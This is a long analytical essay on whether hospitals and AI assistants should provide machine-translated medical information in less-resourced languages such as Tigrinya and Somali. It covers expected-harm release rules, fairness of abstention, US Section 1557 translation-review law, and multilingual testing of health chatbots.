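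A deeper objection is that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. On this view, a hospital does worse by giving a mother the word "insecticide" than by giving her a page she can't read. Vandersluis and Savulescu (2024), in *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare*, make a related argument about medical AI that works badly for groups with little training data. They oppose releasing such a tool to everyone just because it works for most patients, since that would accept harm to the others as "collateral damage".

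A hospital that shares this view can multiply the harm of releasing a text by a weight greater than 1. If half of the errors are caught, a weight of 2 raises the figure for Vietnamese from about 0.21 to 0.41, so the hospital with the poor fallback should withhold the text too.

A very large weight is hard to justify for discharge instructions, though. Vandersluis and Savulescu worry about harming one group to benefit another, but here the family that bears the risk of the Tigrinya page is also the family that may benefit from it. The hospital is also already involved, because it has treated the boy, is sending him home, and will give his mother only an English page if it withholds the Tigrinya one.

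Vandersluis and Savulescu accept exclusion more readily if it adds no harm and the excluded patients can get suitable care without AI. One of their examples is a breast cancer prognosis tool that researchers at Cambridge built with data from almost a million women. The tool excludes men, who get the disease about one-hundredth as often. Advice based on too little data could have harmed the men, and excluding them takes away nothing they had before, so A in the rule is low for them. For a family that goes home with instructions it can't read, A is higher.

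### Consent and neglect

The mother has no way to see a particular error, so she can consent only to a known risk of error, as patients do before an operation. She has to be told, in a language she understands, how often such pages are wrong and what other help she could get tonight. Vandersluis and Savulescu similarly suggest that under-represented patients could receive a tool's results together with its accuracy for their own group. They add the conditions that the tool has to be accurate enough to be clinically useful and that the accuracy figures have to be reliable even though data are scarce. A Tigrinya page doesn't yet meet the second condition, because nobody has published an error rate.

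Consent also means less if the only alternative is an English page, since a worried parent may accept almost anything. So a family can turn down a page that meets the rule, but its consent shouldn't be enough to release one that fails, especially if the patient is a child.

Families may also disagree with the hospital about what counts as harm. Martos and colleagues warn against making assumptions about how families weigh the quality of a translation against its speed. A hospital could describe a few realistic cases to speakers of the language, through an interpreter, and ask whether they would want the page tonight or a better one on Thursday. Their answers would be a better basis for A and H than the guesses of staff who read English.

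The most serious problem with the rule is that it tolerates more errors where patients have been neglected. If a hospital has never hired interpreters, A is high, so the rule allows a high error rate. Suppose the hospital with the telephone interpreter cancels the contract, and A rises from 0.10 to 0.30. The half-checked Vietnamese translation now passes even though it hasn't improved, and the expected harm to Vietnamese families roughly doubles, from 0.10 to about 0.21 per section. Unless someone asks why A is so high, the hospital could use the rule to justify poor service indefinitely.

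The hospital should use the rule only to decide whether to release a translation. Once the contract is gone, releasing the translation is still better for tonight's family than withholding it, because 0.21 is less than 0.30. The mistake was to cancel the contract. When the hospital sets its next budget, it should treat A as something it can change, and compare the price of an interpreter with the harm the interpreter would prevent. It can also make every approval that depends on a high A expire after six months, so that someone has to justify the poor fallback again.

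Neglect can also continue when the tool abstains. *Generalization*, an article on AI in patient care, warns that consistently excluding marginalised groups from a tool could carry past injustice forward. Vandersluis and Savulescu want any exclusion to be temporary, and they want the developer to tell patients why they are excluded and how it plans to end the exclusion. They admit that companies allowed to release a "majority" version first could have less reason to build the rest. To address this, they want regulators to check that the delay has a good scientific reason and that the developer carries out the plan on time. They accept that very small groups may never get a working tool and would then need human services permanently. This could be common, because many languages have few speakers in any one hospital's area.

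### One error limit for every language

Many people would find it fairer to apply the same error limit to every language, so that nobody receives a more dangerous text because of the language they speak. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes the general version of this approach, in which a system answers as many cases as it can while keeping its error rate below a target. This approach is attractive because nobody has to put a number on the harm of abstaining, which can be difficult.

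A fixed limit still implies a value for A. If a hospital sets the limit at 10% and someone catches half of the errors, the hospital acts as if A were 0.05, even if it never considered the number. In Seattle, a 10% limit would have protected all families equally from bad translations, but it would have allowed only Spanish and excluded the other three languages from the service.

A looser limit covers more languages but exposes their speakers to more risk. The next table compares the expected harm per section under three policies, again with H = 1, A = 0.30 and half of the errors caught and corrected.

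| Policy | Spanish | Vietnamese | Simplified Chinese | Somali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release only below a 10% error rate | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Release everything | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| Release if q(1 − d)H is less than A | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

On these assumptions, the 10% limit does unnecessary harm to Vietnamese and Chinese families, and releasing everything harms Somali families. The rule gives the lowest expected harm in every language, but a Somali family still faces more than eight times the expected harm of a Spanish-speaking one. Changing the limit can't close that gap, but a better translation tool or a better fallback could. If the hospital spent its interpreter budget on Somali first and reduced A to 0.10 for that language, the harm to Somali families would fall by two-thirds.

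The hospital could also treat everyone alike by withholding the tool from Spanish speakers until it works in Somali. Vandersluis and Savulescu reject such "levelling down" because it makes one group worse off without helping the other. They rely on the philosopher Derek Parfit's Priority View, which gives benefits to worse-off people more weight, but not absolute priority. This extra weight has little effect on whether to release a given Somali page, because it would apply to both the risk and the benefit to the same family. But it is a strong reason to put Somali first when the hospital pays for translators, interpreters and tests.

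### How abstaining affects different groups

So far the rule has used one error rate per language. A system can also abstain case by case, answering only if its confidence is above a threshold. A single threshold can widen the gaps between groups, even though it looks neutral.

The best-known evidence comes from Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. They trained classifiers on five datasets of photos, X-rays and text, and measured accuracy for each group of cases as the classifiers abstained more. Average accuracy rose on all five. On a dataset that tests whether one sentence follows from another, abstaining on half the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst-served group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst. On a dataset of photos sorted by hair colour, accuracy for the worst-served group fell as the classifier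 abstained more.

Abstaining removes the least confident answers first, so it helps if most errors are low-confidence. In the worst-served groups, a disproportionate number of the errors were confident. In the X-ray dataset, for example, the classifier had to detect fluid around the lung. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, and classifiers can learn to look for the tube. They then tend to miss the fluid in patients who have no tube, who may still be waiting for treatment.

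Jones and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, abstaining raises accuracy for a group that starts with at least half of its answers right and lowers it for a group that starts below half. The conditions concern a score equal to the classifier's confidence in each answer, with a minus sign if the answer is wrong. The distribution of these scores must be symmetric and meet a requirement on its shape, as a bell curve does. The theorem is about classifiers, and nobody has shown that the shape requirement holds for translation. If the result did carry over, abstaining would lower accuracy for the Somali translations, far more than half of which were flawed.

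Research on African languages suggests a less extreme problem. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, tested seven open language models on exam questions in English and 16 African languages. If one correct and one wrong answer were picked at random, the correct one had the higher confidence 82% of the time in English and 60% of the time in the African languages, compared with 50% by chance. So abstaining on the least confident answers still helped a little in the African languages, even though the models were only half as accurate in them as in English.

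Grimbly then held each model to the error rate it had in English. To stay within that rate, the models could answer only 7.6% of the African-language questions on average. If their confidence scores had perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones, they could have answered 50.8%. Low accuracy explains about half of the shortfall, and poor confidence scores explain the rest. Recalibration, which adjusts the scores so that answers with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time, did not change the share they could answer, because it leaves the answers ranked in the same order. This is the clearest measurement of how much a uniform error limit can exclude, but the models were much smaller than today's leading ones, which may well do better, and multiple-choice questions differ from discharge instructions.

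Newer commercial systems show a smaller gap on an easier task. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers from three companies on 1,000 voice-assistant requests, each in 51 languages. The classifiers handled a request automatically if they were at least 90% confident and otherwise passed it to a person. One of them, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, handled 59% of the requests automatically in English, 36% in Swahili and 27% in Javanese. Part of the difference is justified, because the classifiers made more mistakes in most other languages than in English. But even when a classifier was right about a request in both English and another language, it passed the non-English version to a person more often, by 9 to 12 percentage points on average.

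Yao and colleagues also gave each language its own threshold, aimed at a 5% error rate, but English still led by 17 to 19 points. About half of the thresholds produced error rates above 5% on new requests, although the average stayed close to 5%. Translating the requests into English first almost removed the gap at the 90% threshold and reduced the English lead at the 5% target to between 7 and 14 points. A hospital could use this method for questions that patients type in Tigrinya, but not for a discharge page that has to be translated from English into Tigrinya.

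Other work since 2020 supports the warning from Jones and colleagues but doesn't show that abstaining always reduces fairness. *FairlyUncertain* (2024), a set of benchmark tests, found that abstaining clearly reduced errors, but its effect on two common measures of fairness was unreliable, much like the effect of rejecting cases at random. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) proves that a system answers all groups equally often at every threshold only if its confidence is statistically independent of the group. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) says that abstaining based on confidence affects small subgroups unevenly, but it cites a proof that a classifier that has to answer every case can't always meet certain fairness criteria.

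*Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) examines AI predictions about loans and reoffending in the UK. It argues from this unevenness that showing an uncertain prediction with a warning is legally preferable to withholding it. Withholding assumes that people decide better without the prediction, and the paper found little support for that. In one study it cites, most of lenders' decisions to overrule a model were no better than random or favoured people who were already advantaged. The argument applies less well to the Tigrinya page, because a trained lender can check an uncertain prediction against the rest of the file, while the mother has nothing in Tigrinya to check the page against.

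Jones and colleagues found a partial remedy. They trained classifiers to do as well as possible on the worst-served group instead of on average. The groups then had similar accuracy before any abstaining, and abstaining raised accuracy for all of them. The method requires developers to know which group each training example belongs to, which is often difficult with patients but easy with languages. However, developers lack training examples in Tigrinya.

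Until systems perform more evenly across languages, a tool can have a low overall error rate mainly because it rarely answers in some of them. Yao and colleagues recommend reporting the share of requests a system handles in each language. A hospital should ask its vendor for these figures along with the error rate.

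## Meeting legal duties on language access

United States federal law requires a qualified human translator to review machine translations of most medical texts, even if the tool made few errors in testing. The law also requires hospitals to help patients who can't read English, so a hospital can't comply just by switching the tool off.

### The duty to help and the duty to check

Both duties come from Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the US health reform law of 2010. The section bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, and its ban on national-origin discrimination protects people with limited English proficiency. *What is Required Under Title VI and Section 1557* (Youdelman and de Kervor, 2025) says the section applies to virtually every organisation in the US health system, including clinics and insurers.

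Section 92.201 of the federal health regulations (eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*) requires a hospital to "take reasonable steps to provide meaningful access" for each person with limited English proficiency. Its language help must be free, accurate and timely, and must protect the person's privacy and ability to make their own decisions. The rule also covers companions, so it protects the Tigrinya-speaking mother even though her son is the patient.

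The hospital may use machine translation, but a qualified human translator must review the result if at least one of these conditions holds:

1. The text is critical to the person's rights, benefits or meaningful access.
2. Accuracy is essential.
3. The original contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

The regulation doesn't list the documents that meet these conditions. The table applies its wording to some typical hospital texts.

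| Text | Conditions met | Review needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Discharge page with an antibiotic dose | All three | Yes |
| Consent form for an operation | All three | Yes |
| Refusal of financial help, with a deadline to appeal | Rights and benefits | Yes |
| Message telling a patient to "wean down" a medicine | Accuracy, non-literal language | Yes |
| Reminder not to eat before a scan | Accuracy | Probably |
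| Ward menu that lists allergens | Accuracy | Probably |
| Directions to the car park | None | No |

The law firm Sheppard Mullin's *AI In Healthcare Translation And Interpretive Services* (2026) likewise concludes that many health care documents probably meet at least one condition. In 2024, the regulators declined a request to require human review of every machine translation.

The legal conditions for review depend on the text, not on the language or the tool. In a section-by-section comparison, the Seattle software matched professional translators in Spanish but failed badly in Somali. The law requires the same review for both, so a Spanish-speaking family may wait for a check that changes little. But the rule also protects patients at hospitals that have never tested their tool.

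The law also limits what the hospital can use instead. It can't require the mother to bring an interpreter or pay for one. It can rely on her cousin only in two situations:

- There is an imminent threat to someone's safety and no qualified interpreter is immediately available. The cousin can then help until one arrives, who has to confirm or add to what the cousin said.
- The mother asks for the cousin herself, in private, with a qualified interpreter present. The cousin has to agree, the hospital has to document this, and the arrangement has to be appropriate.

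A child may interpret only in the first situation. Staff who speak some Tigrinya can't interpret unless they are qualified. Relatives will still interpret in practice, but the hospital can't include them in its plan.

The safest legal course for the nurse at midnight is probably to use a telephone interpreter that night and provide a reviewed Tigrinya page in the morning. Discharge papers must also include a notice that language help is free. The notice must be in English and at least the 15 languages most common among people in the state with limited English proficiency. If Tigrinya isn't one of them, the mother can't read the notice, so someone has to tell her that free help is available.

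### Emergencies in which the check can wait

The emergency exception to the review requirement comes from a letter, not from Section 92.201 itself. The Office for Civil Rights, the part of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) that enforces Section 1557, sent the letter to health organisations on December 5, 2024 (HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024)). The office accepted that a translator sometimes can't check a text until an urgent situation is over.

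Its example is an emergency medical technician who has to treat someone urgently when no other language help is available. The technician may reasonably use machine translation while someone looks for a qualified interpreter. A qualified human translator then has to check the machine translation "as soon as practicable".

An ordinary discharge at midnight probably doesn't qualify for the exception, because the hospital knows that patients go home at night and can arrange a telephone interpreting service in advance. The case is stronger if the boy needs urgent treatment and the service has nobody who speaks Tigrinya. Even then, the nurse should keep a copy of the translation and the mother's phone number, so that someone can tell her if a check the next day finds an error.

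According to the letter, hospitals should warn patients that a translation may contain errors when the text doesn't need review, as with directions to the car park. This goes further than the regulation, because in 2024 the regulators chose not to require hospitals to tell patients about machine translation.

The letter explains how HHS understood the law, but it isn't binding, and a court could disagree. A hospital that relies on the exception should therefore be able to show that it looked for an interpreter and had the text checked afterwards.

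Under the regulation and the letter, the hospital can't routinely hand out unchecked Tigrinya pages, even if it estimates that they do less harm than an English page. It also can't meet its duty by giving the mother an English page, because she can't read it. The hospital therefore has to pay for people who know Tigrinya.

### Federal law in late 2026

The review requirement is still in force. A federal court struck down parts of the 2024 regulation in October 2025, but only where they extended sex discrimination to gender identity. The official notice of the decision lists the affected provisions, and section 92.201 isn't among them (Federal Register (2026)). The day before that notice appeared, HHS said it would continue to enforce the protections against national origin discrimination.

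The 2024 letter also appears to remain in effect. *Rescission of Office for Civil Rights Documents under Executive Order 14192* (2026) lists several earlier documents that the HHS Office for Civil Rights disavowed or withdrew that January, on subjects such as abortion, foster care and COVID vaccines. The letter isn't among them.

Other federal changes have weakened the support around the rule. In March 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14224, which made English the official language of the United States. According to Youdelman and de Kervor, the order applies only to federal agencies and doesn't change hospitals' duties. It doesn't require the agencies to stop offering services in other languages.

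The Justice Department then withdrew its guidance on limited English proficiency for organisations that receive federal money, effective March 21, 2025 (Department of Justice's *Notice of Rescission of Guidance to Federal Financial Assistance Recipients* (2025)). It published interim guidance on July 14, according to *Trump Administration's Attempts to Dismantle Language Access* (2025) by the immigrants' rights group NILC. That guidance encouraged federal agencies to cut non-essential services in languages other than English and to consider AI translation. The Department of Homeland Security withdrew its own 2011 guidance a year later (AILA's *DHS Notice of Rescission of 2011 Limited English Proficiency Guidance* (2026)).

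Section 92.201 still applies, because withdrawing guidance doesn't change a regulation. But hospitals now have less official help working out what the law requires, and they may conclude that language access is no longer a priority.

The most legally significant change concerns disparate impact, where a practice harms one group more than others even if nobody intended it. For example, a hospital that gives every family the same page in English disadvantages those who can't read it. Until July 2026, HHS could act against such practices under its regulations for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. On July 23, HHS announced a rule that ends this liability with immediate effect. The department will still consider statistical disparities, but only as evidence of intentional discrimination. The Department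 of Justice (2025) had made the same change to its own regulations in December.

The aged-care association LeadingAge says the new HHS rule applies only to Title VI (*HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*). Section 92.201's review requirement also doesn't depend on comparing outcomes between groups. To show a breach, an investigator only has to establish that the text met one of the conditions and that no qualified translator reviewed it.

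The requirement could still be vulnerable in court. HHS justified the July rule by saying Title VI itself bans only intentional discrimination. Section 1557 takes its ban on national-origin discrimination from Title VI, so a hospital could argue that a duty to supply translators goes beyond what the law allows. It's unclear whether a court would accept this argument, but HHS would find the duty more awkward to defend now than two years ago.

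It is also unclear how actively HHS enforces the review requirement. There seems to be no published case about an unreviewed machine translation. The HHS Office for Civil Rights (2026) does still act on communication failures in emergency care. In September 2026, it reached an agreement with a Pennsylvania hospital over the care of a deaf patient in its emergency department, but that case concerned disability rather than language.

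Hospitals have a financial reason to comply even if HHS does nothing. Youdelman and de Kervor cite a study of 35 malpractice and negligence cases from 2005 to 2009 that involved significant language barriers and cost more than $5 million in total. In 32 of them, the providers had not used competent interpreters. The cases predate modern translation tools, but a patient injured after receiving an unchecked translation, or no language help at all, could plausibly bring a similar claim.

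### State laws and guidance in England

Sheppard Mullin explains that California's AB 3030 requires a disclaimer on AI-generated communications with patients if no human has reviewed them, but doesn't require the review. A California hospital could therefore put the right disclaimer on an unreviewed discharge page and still break the federal rule.

AB 3030 waives the disclaimer if a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed the message, whereas the federal rule requires review by a qualified translator. Under a literal reading of the laws, a page that a translator has corrected might still need the California disclaimer. Texas also requires disclosure when AI is used in health care services or treatment.

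Another California bill, AB 1242, would have gone further. According to Sheppard Mullin, its definitions of "qualified translator", "qualified interpreter" and "translation" excluded AI without human review. A committee held the bill on August 13, 2026 (CalMatters' *AB 1242* (2025)), and the legislative session has since ended, so its supporters would have to introduce a new bill. Much of AB 1242 concerned language plans at state agencies, and it might not have changed much for a private hospital.

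Official advice in England is more restrictive than the US rule, which lets a hospital start from a machine translation and have a translator correct it. NHS England's 2018 guidance on interpreting and translation in primary care advises against automated online services such as Google Translate because nobody can assure the quality of the translations. It expects the health service to provide professional interpreting and translation free of charge.

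The English advice against bad translations predates today's large language models, and for Spanish it now looks too cautious. It makes more sense for Somali or Tigrinya, though it doesn't by itself provide good translations.

### What the law leaves open

The hardest case is when the hospital can't find a qualified translator for a language. Section 92.201 has no exception for this. The letter's emergency exception doesn't help either, because it depends on a translator checking the text later.

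For spoken help, HHS allows relay interpreting, in which one interpreter interprets between the patient's language and another non-English language, and a second interprets between that language and English. A speaker of a small Ethiopian language might talk to an English-speaking doctor through Amharic, for example. The definition of a qualified translator doesn't include a similar relay option for written text. It requires skill in both written English and the other language, so someone who checks a translated page against an Amharic version but can't read English doesn't qualify.

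It can also be hard to tell who is qualified. The definition requires demonstrated skill, and according to the 2024 letter, a person's own claim to be proficient isn't enough. Many less-resourced languages may have no recognised exam, so the hospital would need its own way to test people.

If every search fails, the hospital seems to face a choice between breaking the review requirement and leaving the patient without a readable text. It has some leeway because the general duty is only to take reasonable steps. HHS must give substantial weight to how important the communication is, and it also considers how effective the hospital's written procedures are. A hospital that recorded its searches and used a relay interpreter would be in a much better position than one that simply switched the tool off, though that might still not be enough.

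It is also unclear whether speech-based tools count as machine translation. Youdelman and de Kervor say they do, while the HHS letter describes machine translation as text-based. When a conversation requires interpreting, the hospital must offer a qualified interpreter, who has to follow professional ethics. It's difficult to see how software could meet that definition today, but Sheppard Mullin considers the federal framework ambiguous about AI.

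The review requirement also fits chatbots badly. It refers to an "underlying text" and to "source documents", but a hospital chatbot that answers a question directly in Tigrinya has no English original for a translator to check. The hospital still has to provide meaningful access and accurate language help, but the rule wasn't written to address how a translator could review thousands of live answers.

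These rules mostly do not cover chatbots that patients use independently of a hospital. Section 1557 applies to organisations that run federally funded health programmes, to HHS itself and to the insurance marketplaces created by the Affordable Care Act. A company that offers a general chatbot to the public is usually none of these. If the mother photographs the English page at home and asks a chatbot for a Tigrinya version, no translator has to review the answer, and Section 1557 does not require the company to support Tigrinya.

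The nurse can't safely rely on this gap and tell the mother to try an app on her phone. The hospital would arguably be using machine translation for a critical text, and it would still owe her accurate and timely help. If the mother uses the app on her own, the company alone decides whether the app answers in Tigrinya and how reliable the answer has to be.

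## Deciding which languages an AI assistant may serve

Suppose that at two in the morning the mother opens an AI assistant on her phone and asks, in Tigrinya, whether her son is breathing too fast. A translation tool would start from an English text that a clinician wrote. The assistant has to produce the medical answer itself, which adds several ways to fail:

- It can misunderstand the question, for example by mixing up two symptoms.
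- It can have weaker medical knowledge in Tigrinya, because most of the medical text in its training data was in English.
- It can miss a warning sign and give general advice about colds when the boy needs to go back to hospital.

The assistant also has to write the answer in Tigrinya, with all the risks of machine translation in that language. Safeguards against harmful answers also tend to work less well in less-resourced languages.

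### The same health questions in several languages

The most encouraging evidence comes from Rwanda. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (2026), Rutunda, Williams and colleagues asked 101 community health workers to record questions in Kinyarwanda, the main local language, about typical patients. Five large language models answered the questions, as did local doctors and nurses. A panel of senior Rwandan doctors scored the answers to 401 questions in English and 105 in Kinyarwanda on 11 criteria, each from 1 to 5.

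In English, the best models, Gemini-2 and GPT-4o, averaged 4.56 and 4.53. Four of the five models scored an average of 0.15 points lower in Kinyarwanda than in English, but still did better than the local clinicians. The fifth, Meditron-70B, produced nothing usable in Kinyarwanda. The clinicians lost many of their points for leaving things out, and the raters seemed to prefer the models' longer, more structured answers.

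These conditions were easier than the mother's. The health workers had a day of training in describing cases completely, nurses rejected 1,534 of the 7,143 questions for poor quality, and linguists corrected the transcripts of the recordings. So the result shows that models from about 2024 could answer clear, complete questions well in Kinyarwanda, but not whether they could do the same with a worried parent's first message, which may be unclear and incomplete.

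*HealMed* (2026) covers newer models and more languages. It uses the same 1,000 medical test items in nine languages, and two bilingual medical experts checked each translation. Most items ask the model to choose an answer or to judge whether one medical statement follows from another. On these, the five commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored only 1.9 to 5.5 percentage points lower in Thai, Swahili and Zulu than in the six languages with more data. Across all 14 models, though, the average loss compared with English was 15.4 points in Swahili and 28.9 in Zulu. Three models built for medicine had gaps of 13.6 to 20.8 points between the two groups of languages, so a model's medical specialization is not good evidence that it works well in Zulu.

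Ten of the models also wrote free-text answers, which are closer to what patients need. In English, 10.3% of answers scored below 3 out of 5, compared with 47.2% in Swahili and 59.7% in Zulu. Half of the Swahili answers and 64% of the Zulu answers had problems with medical terms, and 31% of the Zulu answers were in the wrong language or mixed languages. Only two of the ten models were commercial, and they did much better in the languages with less data. GPT-5.4 averaged 4.31 in the languages with more data and 4.35 in the others.

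That last result deserves less trust than the multiple-choice scores because an AI judge marked the free-text answers. The team compared the judge's marks with those of medical experts in three languages. Agreement was good in Thai (0.77, where 1 is perfect) but almost absent in Japanese (0.11), and nobody made the comparison in Swahili or Zulu.

*Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 56 mostly older models in 12 languages. Nearly all the models did clearly worse in Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. This is only partly independent support, because *HealMed* took most of its translations from the same project and then had its experts correct them.

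Smaller studies suggest that quality can drop without a similar drop in safety. In *Response Quality of AI-Generated Answers to Orthodontic Patient Concerns*, chatbot answers averaged 3.92 in English and 3.51 in Turkish. Among the models tested in both languages, the gap was largest for empathy (0.69 points) and only 0.12 points for safety. *Cross-linguistic differences in responses to patient queries on osteonecrosis* tested recent models on questions about a hip disease in English and Chinese and found nothing worse than minor omissions. But each model gave only 36 answers per language, and finding no serious failures in 36 answers is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 8%.

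The type of unsafe answer can also change with the language. In *Large Language Model Chatbot Responses to Cancer Survivorship Questions in Hong Kong*, the typical problem in English was advice about services that didn't fit the local context, while in Traditional Chinese it was recommending extra therapies without good evidence. A list of dangers based only on the English answers would have left out the second problem.

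### Missed emergencies

For the mother, the most important thing is whether the assistant recognises an emergency. Jha, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *MATRI*, measured this for a WhatsApp assistant for pregnant women and new mothers in India. Each message goes through four steps:

1. A program looks for the stage of pregnancy or the age of the baby.
2. A safety check compares the symptoms with known dangers at that stage. If it finds one, the user gets a text that experts wrote in advance.
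3. Otherwise, the system searches a collection of approved guidelines for relevant passages.
4. A large language model writes an answer from those passages, and another check can still replace the answer with an expert-written text.

The final check matters a great deal, because it produced 160 of the 263 referrals to care in the test.

Experts wrote 150 patient profiles and labelled each one as an immediate emergency, a case needing same-day care, or neither. The team turned the profiles into questions in English, Hindi and Assamese, a language of north-eastern India. The published rates imply about 45 immediate emergencies per language.

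| Language | Immediate emergencies with no referral | Immediate emergencies referred for the same day only |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 5 |
| Hindi | 1 | 6 |
| Assamese | 3 | 3 |

MATRI underestimated a similar number of emergencies in all three languages, but the worst kind of failure was most common in Assamese. With so few cases, the difference between zero such failures in English and three in Assamese could easily be chance. Even the perfect English score is compatible with missing up to 6% of emergencies. Part of MATRI's safety check uses an English translation of each message, so it could miss a symptom lost in translation, but Jha and colleagues don't report whether this caused the Assamese failures.

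### Answering directly or through English

An assistant could translate the mother's question into English, answer it in English, and translate the answer back. This avoids relying on medical knowledge in Tigrinya, but it adds two translations. Suppose the question is translated correctly with probability a, the English answer is right with probability b, and the answer is translated back correctly with probability c. If the errors are independent, the final answer is right with probability a × b × c. With invented values of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.75, that is about 68%. Answering directly in Tigrinya would be better if it were right more often than that.

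Translating into English may now be the easier part. In Rwanda, linguists left about 96% of GPT-4o's English translations of the questions unchanged, compared with 21% of those from a local translation tool. The linguists had already corrected the Kinyarwanda transcripts, so translations of raw voice messages would probably be worse.

Whether translating a question into English improves the answer depends on the material. In *Evaluating the Performance of DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 Versus OpenAI Models*, GPT-4o answered 75.3% of questions from the Chinese medical licensing exam correctly in Chinese and 83.5% in English translation. But DeepSeek-R1 scored 96% on the Chinese originals, so choosing a model that was good in Chinese helped far more than translating the questions.

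*A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models* found the opposite effect. All 10 models it tested made worse diagnoses when the team translated real patients' histories from Chinese into English. The average score of OpenAI's o3 fell from 0.59 to 0.40. The study attributes the drop to information lost in translation. This seems plausible, because real clinical notes, like parents' messages, are often terse, while exam questions are carefully written.

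Questions about local matters may also be better left in the original language. Models did worse on *CulturALL* (2026), a test about everyday situations in different cultures, when the questions were translated into English than when they were in the original languages. They answered 36.4% of the translated questions correctly. *Performance of ChatGPT in Pediatric Audiology as Rated by Students and Experts* found that ChatGPT's English answers were generally better than its Polish ones, except on a question about Poland. If the mother asks where to take her son at night or which local remedies are safe, translation could remove information the assistant needs.

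Translating the answer from English back into the user's language is the weakest step for a less-resourced language. When de Jesus and Nunes had a large language model translate English medical texts into Tetun, the translations averaged 3.86 out of 5 for fluency, compared with 4.33 for a human translator's, and were also less medically accurate. Any assistant that answers through English loses some quality this way in every answer.

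A mixed approach may work better. *Effects of Cross-lingual Evidence in Multilingual Medical Question Answering* (2026) tested models that looked up evidence before answering. In Basque and Kazakh, searching in both English and the user's language worked best and brought accuracy close to that in major languages. None of these studies had clinicians judge the full round trip through English in a less-resourced language, so a hospital would have to test both routes on its own questions.

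### What a test of a language needs

Verifying a language starts with a narrow description of the task, such as "answer parents' questions in the week after a child leaves the emergency department". The description should specify who asks, whether they type or speak, and what the assistant may advise.

The operator can then list what could go wrong in that task. The makers of Dora, an automated assistant that phones patients after operations, start from specific harms to patients, such as failing to recognise sudden vision loss or inventing a medical answer (AI Engineer, 2026). In the boy's case, the critical failures would include missing fast breathing, giving a wrong dose and telling the mother to wait. Deciding on these before the test prevents a team that wants to launch from explaining a failure away.

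Native speakers have to check the questions as well as the answers. For *CLINIC* (2025), a health test in 15 languages, 22 native speakers each checked 50 of the AI-generated questions. In *HealMed*, experts' corrections shifted the models' multiple-choice and statement scores in Zulu by 5.8 points on average, after adjustment for changes in English. That shift is larger than the gap between language groups for any of the commercial models, so a test that relies on unchecked translations could easily create or hide a gap of this size.

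AI judges aren't good enough yet to replace human raters. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) compared five AI judges with the Rwandan doctors. The best one matched the doctors on only four of the 11 criteria, and most of the judges agreed with the doctors less in Kinyarwanda than in English. The main argument for AI judges is cost, since a human rating cost $9.17 and one from even the most expensive AI judge cost about 12 cents. A hospital could reasonably use an AI judge to find suspicious answers and have native-speaking clinicians decide which ones are dangerous.

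The test questions should resemble what people really send. MATRI's users, for example, write short messages that leave out details and mix languages. Tests should also account for dialect. In *Understanding Acceptability of AI Triage Tools Amongst Underserved Populations*, a Bangladeshi woman in Birmingham worried that a tool would not understand her dialect's word for a symptom. For Tigrinya, the raters and test questions should come from both Eritrea and Ethiopia.

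Speech needs a separate test, because a recognition error changes the question before the assistant answers it. Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues found errors in 33.3% of an AI voice app's interpreting, compared with 4.8% for qualified medical interpreters, with worse results in less common languages. A clinician interviewed for *Caregiver and Pediatric Clinician Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence for Language Services* wanted tests to include men's and women's voices and young and old speakers. Others asked for several native-speaking physicians to approve the translations, and for spot checks after launch.

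Passing a test clears only the model version tested, because an update can make a model worse in a language, as Greyling and colleagues found with isiXhosa. An update can also remove the reason for a restriction, so an operator that never retests could keep blocking a language unnecessarily. In *HealMed*, GPT-4o explicitly declined to answer 2% of the open questions in Zulu and none in English, while the newer GPT-5.4 declined none in either language.

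### Letting one failure block approval

Hussein (2026), in *Voice-first generative artificial intelligence in healthcare requires end-to-end patient-safety validation*, proposes a stricter requirement for voice assistants than a good average score. Before testing, the developer would state the intended use, clinicians would define the critical failures, and the team would decide what evidence it needs. The evidence would cover six areas, from whether the system recognises medically important speech to whether patients understand the spoken answer and can act on it.

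The central idea is a "non-compensatory" safety gate, a requirement that the assistant must meet whatever its other scores are. Hussein illustrates it with a hypothetical assistant that follows up with Somali-speaking patients after surgery. The assistant does well on average but misses a symptom that needs urgent attention, and that failure can be enough to prevent its release. If its scores were simply averaged, hundreds of polite and accurate answers about bandages would outweigh the missed symptom.

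The result depends on how clinicians define the critical failure. If it means giving no referral in an immediate emergency, MATRI would pass in English and fail in Hindi and Assamese. If it also includes sending an emergency to care later the same day, MATRI would fail in all three.

If a single failure blocks approval, an assistant that misses one emergency in 200 has a 78% chance of passing a test with 50 emergencies, but only an 8% chance of passing one with 500. This rule would therefore reward developers for running small tests, unless someone fixes the number of cases in advance.

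Hussein calls the framework an untested proposal and doesn't set universal numerical limits. Nobody has shown that it leads to better decisions or fewer injuries. It also needs to be combined with a rule that accounts for the harm of withholding help, like the error limit described earlier. After a critical failure, an operator could stop, fix the cause and test again, or approve the assistant for a narrower task in the meantime.

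### Where developers draw the line

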